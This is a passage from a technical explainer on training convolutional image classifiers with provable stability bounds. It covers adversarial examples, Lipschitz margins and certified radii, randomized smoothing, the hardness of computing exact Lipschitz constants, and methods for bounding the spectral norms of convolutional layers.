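# Training Convolutional Networks with Provable Stability Bounds

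## What does a stability bound guarantee?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that sorts images into classes. It passes an image through a series of layers, most of which slide small filters across it, and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The network has a provable stability bound if there is a proof of how much the scores can change when the image changes by a given amount. The bound gives a radius for each prediction, and no change to the image smaller than that radius can alter the prediction. Ordinary training yields no useful bound, and researchers have spent about ten years looking for training methods that do.

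Interest in such bounds goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which studied several ordinary classifiers, including the image network AlexNet. The researchers used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. For every image they tried, they found a change too faint to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples; the change itself is an adversarial perturbation. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or about 1.7 of the 255 grey levels into which image files usually divide that scale. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise that left the digits barely readable to people still left about half of the answers right, while adversarial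 perturbations about a sixteenth as strong left none right.

The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the Euclidean distance between the original image x and the perturbed image x′. This distance, written ‖x − x′‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values, and ‖x‖ is the distance of x from pure black. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that two-class convolutional networks with random weights are fragile. For a typical image x with d values, a perturbation with a length of order ‖x‖/√d flips the answer with high probability, and a single step along the gradient finds it. Since ‖x‖ grows roughly like √d, this length stays about the same at any resolution. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions (the nonlinear steps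 between layers), which excludes the popular ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Still, the result suggests that networks are fragile before training, and that something in the training has to remove this fragility.

### From margin to radius

The margin of a prediction is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. (To certify an image whose label nobody knows, one uses the predicted class in place of the correct one.) A large margin looks like safety, but on its own it guarantees nothing. Multiply every score by ten and the margin grows tenfold, while the predictions stay exactly as fragile as before. What counts is the margin relative to the speed at which the scores can change, and the Lipschitz constant L measures that speed. It is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If F(x) is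 the list of scores for image x, then for all pairs of images

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one small photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, classified it with a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

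The rule that turns a margin into a radius comes from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 arises because a perturbation δ can change two scores at once. Suppose it lowers the correct class's score by a and raises the highest rival score by b, so the margin shrinks by a + b. The vector of all scores moves by at most L‖δ‖, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. This holds even if a different rival's score becomes the highest, because the maximum of several numbers cannot rise by more than the largest individual rise. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a = b, where it equals √2 · L‖δ‖. If this is smaller than the margin, the correct class keeps the highest score.

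If a network with L = 1 gives the correct class a score of 1.2 and the runner-up 0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. In the worst case, a perturbation of exactly that length lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.25 each, so they tie at 0.95. Any shorter perturbation leaves the correct class ahead. The same formula gives a lower limit on L for ResNet-56, where a perturbation no longer than 0.07 eliminates a margin of 10.2, so L must be at least about 100.

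Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, get the same factor with a shorter derivation. The difference between two scores is the score list multiplied by a vector with one entry of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. Their version also covers other distances. If one measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value, and defines L to match, the factor becomes 2. Tsuzuku and colleagues refine the bound for networks whose last layer is a plain weighted sum. For each rival class, they replace √2 · L with the constant of the earlier layers times the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, and they used this version in their experiments.

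### Other defences

Once the builder knows L, a certificate takes one forward pass (one run of the image through the network) and holds with certainty. Other defences give less certainty, need more computation, or both. Adversarial training looks for harmful perturbations during training and adjusts the network to withstand them, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and stronger attacks have broken many defences supported only by tests. In complete verification, a solver takes a finished network, an image and a radius, and either proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer or produces one that does. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had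 not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. The paper's own method, randomised smoothing, works with networks of any size, but its guarantee is probabilistic and takes many forward passes.

Smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes the way one queries it. One adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. If that class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer cannot change within the radius

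R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and a 90 to 10 split between two classes, R is 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the lower limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes where no other certified method then worked at all. Sampling also caps the radius: even if all 100,000 copies agree, it stays just under 4σ.

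Both approaches rely on a Lipschitz bound, which the Lipschitz approach builds into the network itself and smoothing obtains by averaging over noise. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the underlying network. Brau and colleagues show that Cohen's radius follows from this fact.

### What the accuracy figures mean

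Researchers report two numbers for a certified classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. If a network gets 80 of 100 images right, and 62 of those 80 have a large enough certified radius, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 62%. The other 18 may also be stable at that radius, because the formula gives only a lower bound on how far each image can be perturbed before its classification changes. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of images the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size.

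In this definition, the test labels determine whether a prediction is correct. A certificate establishes only that the prediction is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes a truck for a ship will have a certificate for "ship". A classifier that gives every image the same answer has an unlimited radius everywhere but is useless. Stability is useful only together with accuracy, so the two figures should be reported together.

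On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also uses a radius of 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change a single colour value by 36 grey levels if all the others stay the same. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), it changes each by about 0.65 of a grey level. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, it changes each value by about 0.09 of a grey level, and a perturbation of length 1 changes each by about 0.66. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 also allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, or 8 in each of a thousand.

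The standard radii, 36/255 for CIFAR and 1 for 224 × 224 images, cover only small changes. Brightening every pixel by one grey level moves a CIFAR image a distance of 0.22 and a 224 × 224 image a distance of 1.52, both outside the radius. A network may well keep the same prediction after this change, but a certificate at the standard radius does not guarantee it. A radius of 1 would also not have covered the average AlexNet perturbation of 2013, which was 1.7 grey levels per value.

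### Bounding a network layer by layer

These guarantees require a value for L, which has to be derived from the layers. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of channels, three for a colour image and often hundreds in later layers. The layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each pair of input and output channels. For each output channel, it places the kernels over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products across all input channels to get one output value. It then moves to the next patch, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. Where the kernel extends past the edge of the image, padding supplies the missing values. Zero padding uses zeros, and circular padding uses values from the opposite edge.

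Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, the bias. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so it has no effect on L. Apart from the bias, a convolution is a linear map, so one could write the image as a column of numbers and the layer as a matrix W. For a CIFAR image and 64 output channels at stride one, W would have 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 200 million entries, although 3 × 3 kernels contain only 1,728 separate weights.

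Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. A matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other has singular values 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, Wx − Wx′ equals W(x − x′), so the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm, and by exactly that factor when the inputs differ along the most stretched direction. The spectral norm is therefore the layer's Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance.

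A matrix Q is orthogonal if its transpose undoes it, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Then ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖², so Q preserves every length and all its singular values equal one. A convolution with this property is called an orthogonal convolution. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length. Luo and colleagues show that the nearest substitute, in which QQᵀ is the identity, never increases a distance but maps some input changes to zero.

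If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants therefore bounds the constant of a network whose layers run in sequence. Szegedy and colleagues applied this rule in 2013 and showed that ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) never increase distances, so they don't increase the product. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the bound is the sum of their constants. A residual block adds its own input to the output of a branch. If the branch has constant 1, the block has a bound of 2, and ten such blocks in a row have a bound of 1,024.

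Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers of weights. Their product is about 790,000. With that value for L, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. The product is usually much larger than the true constant. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. According to Brau and colleagues, the most common design today avoids the large product by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The product is then at most 1, so L = 1 is a valid bound for every image and the radius depends only on the margin.

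## Why can the exact bound of a trained network not be computed?

Every trained network has an exact Lipschitz constant, L. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the network acts as a single matrix plus a constant. The space of images therefore divides into regions, each with its own matrix, and L is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. The obvious way to find L would be to list the regions, compute each norm and take the maximum.

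The exact bound of a trained network cannot be computed because the network can have too many regions. With two input values and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the boundaries are 100 lines that divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, the same 100 neurons can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰. A network with ℓ layers of weights, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d input values has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

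### The hardness theorem

Even a cleverer method probably cannot avoid the list in general. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that it is NP-hard to decide, given two matrices M₁ and M₂ and a number c, whether the network f(x) = M₂ ReLU(M₁x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

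The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, the minimisation of a concave quadratic function on a hypercube. With the sign reversed, it runs as follows. Given vectors h₁, …, hₙ, choose a vector σ of n numbers between 0 and 1 that makes

(h₁·σ)² + … + (hₙ·σ)²

as large as possible. This sum is convex in σ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the hypercube, where every entry of σ is 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ corners.

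Scaman and Virmaux turned the problem into a network by using the vectors h₁, …, hₙ as the columns of M₁ and having M₂ add up the outputs of all the hidden neurons. The vector σ marks each neuron as on (1) or off (0). For inputs that produce the pattern σ, the network's matrix has a single nonzero row, with entries h₁·σ, …, hₙ·σ, and its squared norm is the sum above. The vectors h₁, …, hₙ are linearly independent, so every on-off pattern occurs for some input. L² is therefore the maximum of the quadratic problem, and an efficient way to compute L would also solve that problem.

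Each hidden neuron's weights in these networks can be drawn as an arrow, and L is the length of the longest arrow that can be made by adding some of them together. With the arrows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the greatest length is √2, reached by adding the first two. Adding the third as well cancels the first and leaves a length of 1.

The theorem concerns dense networks, in which every neuron receives every input. But a dense network is also a convolutional network on a one-pixel image, with one channel per input value and 1 × 1 kernels, so computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard for convolutional networks too. It remains hard for larger images, because 1 × 1 kernels can apply the same small network to each pixel separately, and the whole network then has the same Lipschitz constant as the small one.

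### Approximate answers and few inputs

A good approximation of the constant would be enough for a certificate, but *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) showed that even this is hard to compute for two common distances, the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of N^(1−c), where N is the length of the network's description and c is any positive constant, so the guaranteed error grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that solving the problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Jordan and Dimakis also wrote a program, LipMIP, that computes the exact constant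 for these two distances over a bounded set of inputs. It takes exponential time in the worst case, and they thought it unlikely to scale to large image classifiers.

For networks with three layers of weights, approximating L within any factor is NP-hard, even for Euclidean distance. The proof uses a two-layer network whose output is positive somewhere if a hard puzzle has a solution, and nowhere otherwise. Its output is passed through one more ReLU. If the puzzle has no solution, the new network outputs zero everywhere and L = 0; if it has one, L is positive. An estimate within any factor of L, even a million, must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

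The problem may still be hard when the network has few inputs. Listing the regions of a two-layer network with d inputs takes time of order nᵈ, which is polynomial for each fixed d but already 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 and d = 10. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, as in 2ᵈ · n², which is about a billion for the same numbers. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. W[1]-hard problems almost certainly have no such algorithm, just as NP-hard problems almost certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

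Froese and colleagues proved that computing L for two-layer ReLU networks is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether one can pick a node of each colour so that every two of them share an edge. Their network has k + 1 inputs, and its neurons form T = k + k(k−1)/2 groups, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. If such nodes exist, all the groups can be active at once and L is at least 8T². If not, at every input at least one group is inactive, and L is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, answering the graph question means deciding whether L is at least 288 or at most 280. Under the exponential time hypothesis, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.

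Depth makes L hard to compute even when the network has a single input number. The function 2·min(x, 1 − x) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, and applying it n times gives a zigzag with 2ⁿ pieces. In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) used each piece to represent one way of setting n true-or-false variables. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor below 22/21, or about 5%, unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms. Such a problem is called APX-hard, which means that approximating it beyond some fixed accuracy is itself NP-hard.

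### Convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Convexity makes it possible to find the network's lowest output efficiently, but it does not by itself make L easy to compute, since the networks in the 2018 proof are already input-convex, with output weights of 0 and 1. It remained open whether L becomes tractable when there are few inputs.

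Computing the exact bound for Euclidean distance remains hard even when the network is convex in its inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer and at most nine nonzero weights per hidden neuron. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to every distance of the form (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where p is a fixed rational number above 1 and p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. It also reports that an AI pipeline independently proved the Euclidean case.

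The two distances that Jordan and Dimakis studied are easier here, and the picture of arrows shows why:

- If one measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes (p = 1), L is the largest single coordinate, ignoring sign, that a sum of arrows can have. To maximise a coordinate, add all the arrows that are positive in it; to minimise it, add all the negative ones. That takes 2d attempts.
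- If one measures a perturbation by its largest single change (p = ∞), L is the largest sum of absolute coordinates. One has to try each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs, which is feasible for ten inputs and hopeless for an image.

Froese and colleagues obtained both results for input-convex networks of any depth. For Euclidean length, the best sum may point in any direction, so no such short list of attempts is enough. A fixed accuracy, say 1%, is still attainable when d is small, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana showed that the computing time needed for higher accuracy must grow faster in higher dimensions, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

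### Why the product of the layers is loose

The product of the layers' spectral norms takes much less computation than the exact bound, but it can be far too large. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a two-layer network. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two entries after the ReLU. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, while the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

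When x moves from 3 to 5, the first layer's output moves from (3, −3) to (5, −5), a distance of 2√2. ReLU turns these pairs into (3, 0) and (5, 0), which are only 2 apart, and the final sum moves from 3 to 5. The second layer would stretch by √2 only if both its inputs rose together, and the first layer never makes them do so. Ten copies of this network in sequence still compute |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so the constant is still 1 while the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

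The same thing happens in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product is exact only if each activation step maps the most stretched output direction of one layer onto the most stretched input direction of the next. ReLU can only keep entries or set them to zero, so it rarely does this. In an idealised case with very wide layers, random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, the product overstates L by a factor of about π at every activation step. Five layers have four such steps, so the overall factor in this case is about 97.

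To measure the gap, Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search comes close to the true constant. With ten layers the product was 19,248 and the search gave 17.1. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a search gives only a lower limit on L:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip estimate | Largest stretch found |
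|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

SeqLip, their refinement of the product, treats neighbouring layers in pairs and looks for the worst on-off pattern between them. In wide layers it uses a greedy search that may miss the worst pattern, so the figures in that column are estimates and cannot support a certificate. The search in the last column probably fell short too, so part of the gap may be real stretch that it missed.

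### Semidefinite estimation

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found a tighter bound that is still a proof. The product bound uses one fact about ReLU, that its output never changes by more than its input. But the output also changes in the same direction as the input or not at all. If the input to a neuron changes by Δu and its output by Δy, then Δy lies between 0 and Δu, so

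Δy · (Δu − Δy) ≥ 0.

This property is called slope restriction, because the line between any two points on the activation's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. The smooth activations tanh and sigmoid have it too.

The method, LipSDP, gives each neuron k a nonnegative weight λₖ and looks for the smallest number ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ λₖ Δyₖ(Δuₖ − Δyₖ)

for all values of Δx and the Δyₖ, where Δf is the resulting change in the network's output. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖ ≤ √ρ · ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a valid bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best weights under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

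On |x|, the method gives the exact answer. Let x change by t and the two neurons' outputs by a and b. With both weights equal to 1,

t² − (a + b)² = 2a(t − a) + 2b(−t − b) + (a − b − t)².

Slope restriction makes the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the third is a square. The output therefore changes by at most |t|, which gives a bound of 1. Applying the same identity to each of the ten copies in turn gives a bound of 1 for the whole chain, compared with 1,024 from the product. This is consistent with the hardness theorems because LipSDP in general gives only an upper bound. LipSDP allows every combination of slopes between 0 and 1, including many that no pair of inputs produces.

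The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every input value and every hidden neuron. A single layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 outputs, so its block alone would have about 4.3 billion entries. Fazlyab and colleagues offered two versions that need less computation, with one weight per neuron or per layer, and one that needs more, with a weight for every pair of neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) point out in *ECLipsE* that a later counterexample showed the pairwise version can fail, while the other two remain valid.

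Xu and Sivaranjani split the large condition exactly into a chain of smaller ones, each about the size of one layer's weight matrix. They then choose the weights λ one layer at a time. Their faster version computes these weights with a formula instead of a solver. On deep dense networks this cut the running time by a factor of up to several thousand, with bounds close to those of earlier methods. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) also work layer by layer in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, but they exploit the structure of convolutions and include pooling layers. They tested their method on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows a separate slope range for each neuron, which tightens the bound near a given input, where many ReLUs cannot switch on or off.

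### Choosing the weights instead

The hardness theorems concern the worst case. Under the stated conjectures, no efficient algorithm can return the exact constant of every network, but the constant of a particular network may be easy to compute. One can also choose the weights so that a bound is known from the start. With 1-Lipschitz layers, for example, L is at most 1 under every on-off pattern, so this bound doesn't require a search over patterns.

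A loose bound is still a problem in such a network. Dividing both layers of the |x| network by √2 brings each spectral norm down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, and ten copies in sequence compute |x|/1,024. The bound is still 1, but the output barely changes with the input, and a classifier with scores like this has small margins and small certified radii. *LipKernel* (2024) addresses this by deriving the layers from a semidefinite condition like that of LipSDP. The more common remedy is to keep the product of spectral norms as the bound and look for layers that shrink vectors as little as possible, which requires control over the singular values of each convolution.

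## What does it cost to measure one convolution?

The spectral norm of a single layer is far easier to compute than the exact constant of a whole network. Standard algorithms find all the singular values of a matrix in time that grows with the cube of its size. But a convolution's matrix is enormous, and training changes its weights at every step. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, and its 4.3 billion entries take up 17 gigabytes in single precision (four bytes per number). *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the size of the matrix for a typical first layer on ImageNet, which has only 9,408 weights, as 802,816 × 150,528, or about 121 billion entries.

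Measuring convolutions throughout training multiplies the work. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a common image network with 20 convolutional layers, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 images. This takes about 39,000 steps, so a method that checks every convolutional layer at every step must compute nearly 800,000 norms.

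### Power iteration

Power iteration is the usual way to find the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of a big matrix W. It starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. Each step stretches v most along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For a convolution, the computer doesn't have to store W, because it can multiply by W by running the layer and by Wᵀ by running the transposed convolution, which training already uses to compute gradients. The computation per step grows with the number of pixels, and the method works for both zero and circular padding.

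Its weakness is that the estimate can be too low. W stretches no vector of length 1 by more than the spectral norm, so the length of Wv is less than the norm unless v points in a direction that W stretches most. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.9), which has 1 and 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has a spectral norm of 1. Starting from v = (1/√2, 1/√2), the first step gives √((1 + 0.81)/2), or 0.951. The second gives 0.962 and the tenth 0.998.

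Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. On 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000, Delattre and colleagues found that full convergence took at least 90 iterations, and up to 5,000 in some runs. Training code rarely runs that many. Because the weights change little between training steps, a common shortcut is to reuse the previous v and run one iteration per training step.

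This is good enough for a rough penalty on large norms, but a certificate needs an upper bound, and an estimate that is too low can make the certificate false. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) names five-step power iteration as one of the two most widely used estimators, and divides the kernel by the estimate whenever the estimate exceeds 1. The paper states that this keeps the layer's norm at or below 1, but that is only guaranteed if the estimate is not too low. For diag(2, 1.8), five steps from a vector with equal entries give an estimate of 1.970, and the rescaled matrix still has a norm of 1.015.

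### One block per frequency

The other popular estimator is exact but requires circular padding. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, built it on the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a stripe pattern that completes a whole number of cycles across the image and a whole number down it, and an n × n image has n² such frequencies. A circular convolution treats every position alike, so it preserves each wave's frequency. It can change only the strength and position of the stripes, and one complex number describes both changes.

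In a layer with c input and c output channels, the part of the input at frequency (u, v) is a list of c complex numbers, one per channel. The layer multiplies this list by the c × c matrix

P(u, v) = Σ K(p, q) · e^(2πi(up + vq)/n).

The sum runs over the positions (p, q) in the kernel, and K(p, q) is the matrix of weights at that position, with one entry for each pair of output and input channels. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular and the layer does not mix them, so the singular values of the layer are the singular values of all these blocks combined, and its spectral norm is the largest norm of any block. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, this replaces the matrix of 4.3 billion entries with 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64, or 4.2 million entries in total.

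The computing time is of order n²c²(c + log n), compared with n⁶c³ for the full matrix. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 290 million operations for this layer instead of 280 trillion. Running the layer once on one image, with 3 × 3 kernels, takes about 38 million. Sedghi and colleagues wrote the whole calculation in two lines of Python.

The spectral norm of a one-channel kernel on a single row of pixels can be worked out by hand. With the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), each output is the sum of a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, divided by √2. On a ring of four pixels, the four blocks are single numbers of size √2, 1, 0 and 1, so the spectral norm is √2, the largest of them. The √2 comes from a row of equal values, where neighbours add up, and the 0 comes from a row that alternates between +1 and −1, where they cancel. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a shortcut for one-channel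 layers. The absolute value of the sum of the kernel's entries is always a singular value, and it is the largest one if all the entries are positive.

### Clipping the singular values

Singular value clipping uses the same blocks to correct a layer whose norm is too large. In each block, it lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit, then it transforms the blocks back into a kernel. The result has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original of any matrix whose norm is within the limit. It is still a convolution, but its kernel can be as large as the image.

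A 3 × 3 kernel consists of nine weight matrices, which determine all 1,024 blocks. Clipping changes each block separately, and usually no set of nine matrices can produce all the clipped blocks. The inverse transform then returns 1,024 weight matrices, one for every position in the image. Setting all but those in the original nine positions to zero restores the kernel's size but breaks the limit.

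On the ring of four pixels, clipping the block of size √2 to 1 subtracts (√2 − 1)/4, about 0.104, from every entry of the kernel. The kernel (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) becomes (0.604, 0.604, −0.104, −0.104), which has norm 1 but covers the whole ring. Cutting it back to its first two entries raises the norm to 1.207. Another round of clipping and cutting gives 1.104, and the next gives 1.052. Each round halves the excess over 1, so the norm approaches 1 without reaching it.

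Alternating the two operations indefinitely converges to a small kernel within the limit. Sedghi and colleagues ran one round every 100 training steps and found the norms already close to the target. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the test error of a 32-layer network from 6.2% to 5.3%. It worked well for ordinary training, but a certificate needs the limit to hold exactly or a separate bound on any remaining excess. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, judged that clipping takes too many computationally intensive rounds to give large networks a provable bound.

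### What zero padding changes

Most convolutional networks use zero padding, and the blocks then no longer give the exact singular values, because the border interrupts the waves. The circular norm can even be smaller than the true norm. For example, the kernel (1/√2, −1/√2) subtracts neighbouring pixels, so it stretches a row the most when the signs alternate. On a row of three pixels, circular padding makes the first and last pixels neighbours, so two neighbours must have the same sign, and the norm is 1.225. Zero padding doesn't join the ends, so the signs can alternate along the whole row, and the norm is 1.274.

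The formula for P(u, v) also applies to frequencies between the whole numbers. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) proves that the zero-padded norm never exceeds the largest block norm over all frequencies, whole or fractional. This is because a zero-padded image behaves like a small piece of a much larger circular image that is zero everywhere else, and a larger circle has more closely spaced frequencies. In the example, the largest block norm is √2, reached by perfect alternation. Circular padding uses only an n × n grid of these frequencies, so any bound that holds for every frequency is valid for both kinds of padding and for images of every size.

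### Bounds from the kernel alone

The simplest such bound uses the flattened kernel, the matrix that turns one patch of h × w input pixels into one output pixel. It has one row per output channel and one column per value in the patch, counting all input channels. For 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels, it is 64 × 576, regardless of the image's size. Miyato and colleagues (2018) used this matrix's spectral norm in place of the layer's norm when they trained image generators.

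The flattened kernel's norm can be too low when used in place of the layer's norm. The kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) flattens to a single row with norm 1, but the layer's norm is √2. Ten such layers in sequence multiply a row of equal values by 32, although the product of their flattened norms is 1.

The missing factor comes from the overlap between patches. If the flattened norm is s, the squared length of each output pixel is at most s² times the squared length of its patch. Adding up all the patches counts each input pixel at most hw times, because it belongs to at most that many patches. Therefore

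‖Wx‖² ≤ s² · hw · ‖x‖²,

and the layer's spectral norm is at most √(hw) times the flattened norm. This argument also covers zero padding, where pixels near the border simply belong to fewer patches. For the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) the factor is √2 and the bound is exact. A 3 × 3 kernel that only copies the image has norm 1, but its bound is 3. Over ten layers of this kind, the product of the bounds would be about 59,000 times too large.

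Singla and Feizi tightened the bound by flattening the kernel into a matrix in four ways. The matrix's rows can stand for the output channels alone, or for the output channels combined with the kernel's rows, its columns, or both. They proved that √(hw) times the matrix's norm is an upper bound in every case, so one can use the smallest of the four. In the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the four bounds were 47.3, 46.4, 28.9 and 77.3, and the exact circular norm was 15.9. In the later layers, the smallest bound was at most about 1.55 times the exact norm. Each bound took about 0.03 seconds to compute, while the Fourier blocks of those later layers took 3 to 16 seconds.

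Yi gives a bound that is even faster to compute, the sum of the spectral norms of the weight matrices K(p, q). It follows from the formula for P(u, v) because every wave factor there has size 1. On the 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-18, computing this bound took less than a tenth of the time needed for the flattening bound that Yi compared it with, and its value was between 1.26 and 2.2 times the circular norm.

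### The tensor norm

Flattening loses accuracy because it ignores the shape of a wave. In a flattened kernel, the most stretched vector can be any pattern over the combined channels, rows and columns. A wave is more restricted, since it is the product of a pattern across the rows and a pattern across the columns. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, keep this restriction. They treat the kernel as an array with four indices and define its tensor norm as the largest value of

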